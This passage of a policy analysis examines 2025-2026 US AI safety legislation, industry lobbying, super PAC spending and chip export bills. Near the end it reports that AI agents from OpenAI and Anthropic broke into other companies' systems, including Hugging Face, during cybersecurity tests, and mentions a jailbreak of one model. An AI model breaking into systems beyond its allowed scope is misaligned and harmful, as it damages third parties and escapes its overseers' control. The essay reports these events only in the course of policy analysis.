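If Anthropic keeps to this position, it will no longer share the other companies' main goal. A federal floor would not spare OpenAI from separate evaluations in Massachusetts, and it would give the trade associations very little. It would also make a deal in Congress harder, since supporters of a strong law usually offer the industry preemption in return. The reaction to Amodei's latest proposals suggests as much. On December 1, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that they had met with "a chilly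 reception" outside Anthropic.

### Can safety advocates rely on one company?

Anthropic has been useful to safety advocates partly because other companies can't easily dismiss it as ignorant of the technology. But the draft shows a risk in letting one company represent the case for safety rules. Legislators who see a bill from the company best known for its caution may assume that no one could reasonably ask for stricter rules. OpenAI used the Illinois law in a similar way when it argued against stricter rules in Massachusetts. If Politico had not published Anthropic's draft, opponents of the FRONTIER Act might have quietly cited it as evidence that even Anthropic wanted weaker rules.

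Anthropic also had its own interests in the dispute, because it would have to follow any federal law and the government had already forced it to withdraw two models. Mowshowitz argued that the company feared the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's inability to control everyone else. That may be too harsh, since someone who cared only about safety could also worry about officials using a blocking power to punish a company they dislike. But although the forced withdrawals gave Anthropic a good argument for judicial review, they also gave it a selfish reason to want it.

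Amodei asked critics not to dismiss Anthropic's views automatically as self-interest. He said that by training and releasing models, Anthropic learns things outsiders cannot easily see, such as how a rule might create bad incentives. This is probably true, and the better parts of the draft support it. It is sensible to use Anthropic's knowledge without treating its endorsement as proof that a bill is strong enough.

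Amodei also said Anthropic had concluded in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that Anthropic did not yet count itself as large. He said SB 53 also required compromises to get a large company other than Anthropic to stop opposing it. If so, Anthropic's support alone was not enough to secure a law, and a less enthusiastic company could decide how strong the bill would be. Amodei has an interest in this account because it explains why Anthropic accepted weaker laws, but it fits what happened in California, where SB 53 passed after OpenAI, Google and Meta had stopped fighting it.

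The episode was encouraging in one respect, because advocacy groups, lawyers and bloggers criticized Anthropic's draft and the company promised changes within days. The critics could do this because they did not depend on the company's judgment and had a stronger bill to compare the draft with. Two members of Congress had written that bill and published it for comment, whereas Anthropic had shared its draft privately.

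### Who is paying for the election campaigns?

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Most of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-known one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It supports candidates from both parties who prefer a national framework to state laws. In January 2026, it said it had raised $125 million in 2025.

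Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are weak evidence of OpenAI's position. But they became awkward a few months later, when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill while its president was funding a campaign against state regulation.

Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. The group and its allied super PACs support candidates who favor AI safeguards. One of the first they supported was Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. In his December statement, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had paid for efforts to counter Leading the Future.

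Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state elections. By early 2026, it had put about $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a committee for California. State elections are a logical focus for a company worried about state laws, and state legislative races cost much less than races for Congress.

On these early figures, Leading the Future and Meta's committees had about $190 million between them, more than nine times Anthropic's $20 million contribution. The totals are not entirely comparable, since some come from company announcements and others are pledges. Public filings can't fully solve this problem because super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit such as Public First Action usually doesn't have to. Anthropic's contribution is public because the company announced it.

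### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first major target. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerrold Nadler was giving up. By late February 2026, the group's network had spent more than $1 million against him, while a super PAC allied with Public First Action had planned to spend about $450,000 supporting him.

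The attack ads said little about AI safety. They criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. Yet Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was among Leading the Future's backers. The group probably expected Democratic voters in Manhattan to care more about deportations than about incident reports. The primary was therefore a poor test of what voters thought about the RAISE Act. Bores also used the attacks to raise money and attract publicity, so some of the spending may have helped him.

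The campaign may have been aimed less at Manhattan's voters than at other legislators. A state senator considering sponsoring an AI bill may be deterred just by knowing that a group with more than $100 million targeted Bores, even without knowing exactly how the ads affected him.

### Has the money changed how legislators behave?

A super PAC's record of wins is weak evidence of its influence, because the group can support people who were going to win anyway, and a candidate who already opposed regulation before receiving help has not changed position. Stronger evidence would be legislators changing a bill or a vote after a group started spending against them.

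There is little evidence of this so far. The closest case is Governor Hochul's weakening of the RAISE Act soon after Leading the Future began attacking Bores, but California's new law is a simpler explanation.

Several legislators did the opposite of what the group wanted. Andrew Gounardes tried again to require outside verification in New York, the Illinois House unanimously passed its audit requirement, and three Republicans signed on to the FRONTIER Act. Bores also stayed tough on the companies. In October, he joined the critics of Anthropic's draft, even though an Anthropic-funded group had supported his campaign.

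These examples don't rule out an effect, because they include only people who went ahead. A legislator who quietly decided not to introduce a bill would leave no vote or amendment. Threats can also work without public spending. Amodei said in December that an investor had made extreme threats in 2024 to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright. He did not name the investor. Anthropic did not give in, but a state legislator with a small campaign fund might find it much harder to refuse.

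## What else could explain which provisions survived?

Lobbying and campaign money determine a provision's survival only if legislators would have acted differently without them. A provision may also have failed because it was badly designed or because one governor disliked it. And a company may have endorsed a bill because the bill was already weak, in which case the endorsement does little to explain why it passed.

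### Were the deleted provisions worse?

If legislators judged provisions on their merits, the ones they deleted should have had more serious flaws than the ones they kept. An objection that defeated a provision in one state should also have defeated it in the next, unless someone had answered it.

Outside audits had a serious flaw. Even the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which defends the Illinois requirement, accepts that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. It also found promises in developers' frameworks that are too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input." A company keeps that promise whether or not it consults anyone, so an auditor could never find a violation. The center suggests a state agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

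But the trade associations made much the same objection in Illinois, and the audit survived there. The explanation fits California even less well. Wiener removed SB 53's audits even though they would not have started until 2030, two years later than Illinois's, which would have given auditors more time to develop their methods. The explanation fits New York better, since it allowed far less time to prepare.

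Illinois may also have chosen a compliance audit on the merits, because it is easier to carry out than an independent evaluation. But EU negotiators dropped outside audits and kept the requirement that developers evaluate their most powerful models themselves. If immature testing methods had been the main problem, that requirement should have been harder to keep than the audits.

The case for liability is also disputed. In a standard analysis from 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of lawsuits works well when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and badly when the companies could not pay for the harm. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophes. Suppose a $50 million precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost. But a developer worth $30 billion can't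 lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $30 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers would pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened. Ball, who favors protecting certified developers from some lawsuits, sees shortcomings in relying on liability during the transition to advanced AI.

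This disagreement fits what happened to the state bills. Neither SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care nor the liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois became law. Legislators may have preferred to leave the question of liability to the courts, although each proposal also had powerful opponents.

Thresholds based on computing power are the clearest example of a flawed provision that survived. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, get much of their ability from training after the main run. Ball pointed out in 2025 that many thresholds written before these models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Developers also update their models almost every week, so it can be unclear which version a rule covers.

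Ball estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by around 400 percent a year. If developers needed only a quarter as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years. It would fall below even the EU's threshold without being any less dangerous. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, and would cover everything a frontier developer builds and how it manages safety internally.

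Legislators have added tests based on revenue or spending, but the EU, California, New York and Illinois all kept a computing threshold. One political reason is that a high threshold exempts most companies, so fewer of them have a motive to oppose the bill.

AEI makes a broader argument on the merits, that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. This could explain why disclosure survived in all three states while release bans survived in none. But it does not explain why the EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, a duty at least as open-ended as New York's release ban was. Overall, the merits seem to explain the details of the surviving provisions, such as their start dates, better than they explain which ones survived.

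### Do companies endorse only weak bills?

Suppose legislatures consider ten mild AI bills and ten strict ones, and pass eight of the mild bills and two of the strict ones without regard to what companies want. A developer endorses only the ten mild bills, because it already does what they require. Endorsed bills then become law four times as often as the others, 80 percent compared with 20 percent, even though the endorsements had no effect.

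SB 53 looks much like the mild bills in this example. Anthropic endorsed it after Wiener had cut it down to mostly what developers already did. Illinois is a less obvious case because no state had required a compliance audit before. But developers can keep their promises vague, so endorsing the audit did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to much.

Better evidence would be a company supporting a duty it did not yet meet, before legislators had weakened the text. In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests and a power to block releases, which went far beyond publishing a framework. However, a company risks less by proposing something in a blog post than by supporting a bill that might pass, and the draft Anthropic later showed to Congress would have made it quite difficult to block a release.

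Anthropic's support for Section 164 in Massachusetts is a better test because the section would impose a demanding duty and is part of an actual bill. If it became law, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had picked a weak provision that was bound to pass, unless Anthropic already paid for comparable evaluations every 120 days. A selfish motive would cast doubt on Anthropic's sincerity, but it would not show that Anthropic's support had no effect on the result.

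Mild bills that no large developer endorses would also be a useful comparison. If they pass as often as endorsed ones, the endorsements probably have little effect.

### How much can one officeholder decide?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul replaced most of the RAISE Act. If individual officeholders decide which provisions survive, the outcome should change when a new one takes office, even if the companies' positions stay the same. None of the state cases allows a clean test of this. In California, the same governor vetoed one bill and signed the next, but the second bill was milder, so his preferences alone can't explain the difference. Hochul and Illinois's Governor Pritzker made different choices, but on different bills.

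A governor can also influence a bill without vetoing it. Wiener wrote SB 53 so that Newsom would sign it, and he may have dropped some provisions because of objections that Newsom never had to make in public.

A president can act without legislators, as the Trump administration did when it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Companies had no bill to support or oppose, but Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in one of the models, Fable 5. If that warning prompted the controls, one executive had more influence than most companies get from months of lobbying. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, so this was not a conventional industry split.

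Individual members of Congress have much less power to get a law passed. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee, has called for new AI rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. As chair, he could hold a hearing but not make the Senate vote on his proposals.

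### Did public opinion or the summer's incidents matter?

Americans wanted AI rules before most of these laws existed. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of adults favored rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

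Public opinion this favorable probably makes it easier to pass some kind of safety law. But it can't easily explain why Illinois kept an audit that California dropped, unless voters in the two states disagreed about audits. Few voters are likely to have a view on them. Politicians may also see little to gain from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

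The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to influence the state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. All three state legislatures had passed their laws by then.

The incidents did get Congress's attention. On July 23, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

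Hawley then held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to testify, Hawley said. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes Hawley's case for liability: "if you break it, you pay for it." Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that existing laws might offer some ways to hold developers responsible. The day before the hearing, a legal group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Instead of money, the group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

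Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). But the senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead, and none of these bills had become law by early December.

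The incidents don't seem to have settled the companies' disagreement over independent evaluations. OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators in August to oppose Section 164, weeks after its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. It later called for a stronger SB 53, so the incidents may have changed its position on some rules, but too late to affect the laws already enacted.

### A test from outside safety law

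The GAIN AI Act of 2025 was about chip exports, not the safety of AI models, but it divided the technology industry unusually clearly. It would have made chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the measure, and the Senate added it to the annual defense bill. The Senate passed that bill 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version omitted the measure, so its supporters still had to get it into the final text.

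Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported it, while Meta and Google took no public position. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* described a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers. The cloud companies had an obvious interest in the rule, which would have given them better access to scarce chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want the same chips, but Amodei has also long argued that exporting such chips to China is dangerous, comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

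Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the measure. Nvidia said it was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. If that were completely true, the rule would have caused Nvidia little more than paperwork and delay, so its intense lobbying suggests it expected to lose sales.

The measure also drew criticism on its merits. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared it to the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip export controls that Trump rescinded before companies had to comply. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* also argued against the measure.

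The White House was probably the larger obstacle. In September, its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In early December, congressional negotiators left it out of the final defense bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia but reported that the White House had also lobbied against the measure.

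It is hard to separate Nvidia's influence from the White House's own reasons for opposing the bill. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. But *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Sacks wanted Chinese AI to depend on American chips so that China had less reason to develop its own. That same month, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips, with 25 percent going to the US Treasury. The bill failed even though Amazon and Microsoft, two of the richest companies in the world, supported it.

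### What changed in 2026?

Congress tried again with a stricter bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and give Congress at least 30 days to block sales of somewhat weaker ones, such as the H200. It drops the rule that American customers must come first but gives the large cloud companies another benefit, an exemption from some licensing requirements when they install chips in friendly countries. Sacks publicly agreed with a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January, 42 to 2.

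By July, the bill and two others were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. According to a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), all three faced significant opposition from the technology industry, and the administration had not yet taken a public position on them.

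Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting China's access to Nvidia chips (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). Within days, the Commerce Department issued a new export rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described as the first policy response to the scandal.

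On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to add all three to the defense bill. The bills are not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate for the bills put the chance that at least a couple would pass at as much as 65 percent. Darrell West of Brookings expected Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted the military spending.

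The scandal cannot explain all of this progress, since the House committee and senior senators had backed the bills months earlier. But their predecessor, the GAIN AI Act, had also made it into the Senate's defense bill before negotiators dropped it, so the scandal may have helped the new bills past the stage where that act failed. The hacking incidents had no comparable effect on AI safety bills, perhaps because those bills were less far along. The chip bills were nearly finished when the scandal broke, while the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it the same week they learned of the OpenAI hack.

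Nvidia's position may also have changed. At a hearing on December 3, Banks reminded Huang of the campaign against the GAIN AI Act and said, "now you're saying you're for it?" If Nvidia has changed its position, it did so after the new restrictions had become likely to pass, so its support would do little to explain why they passed.
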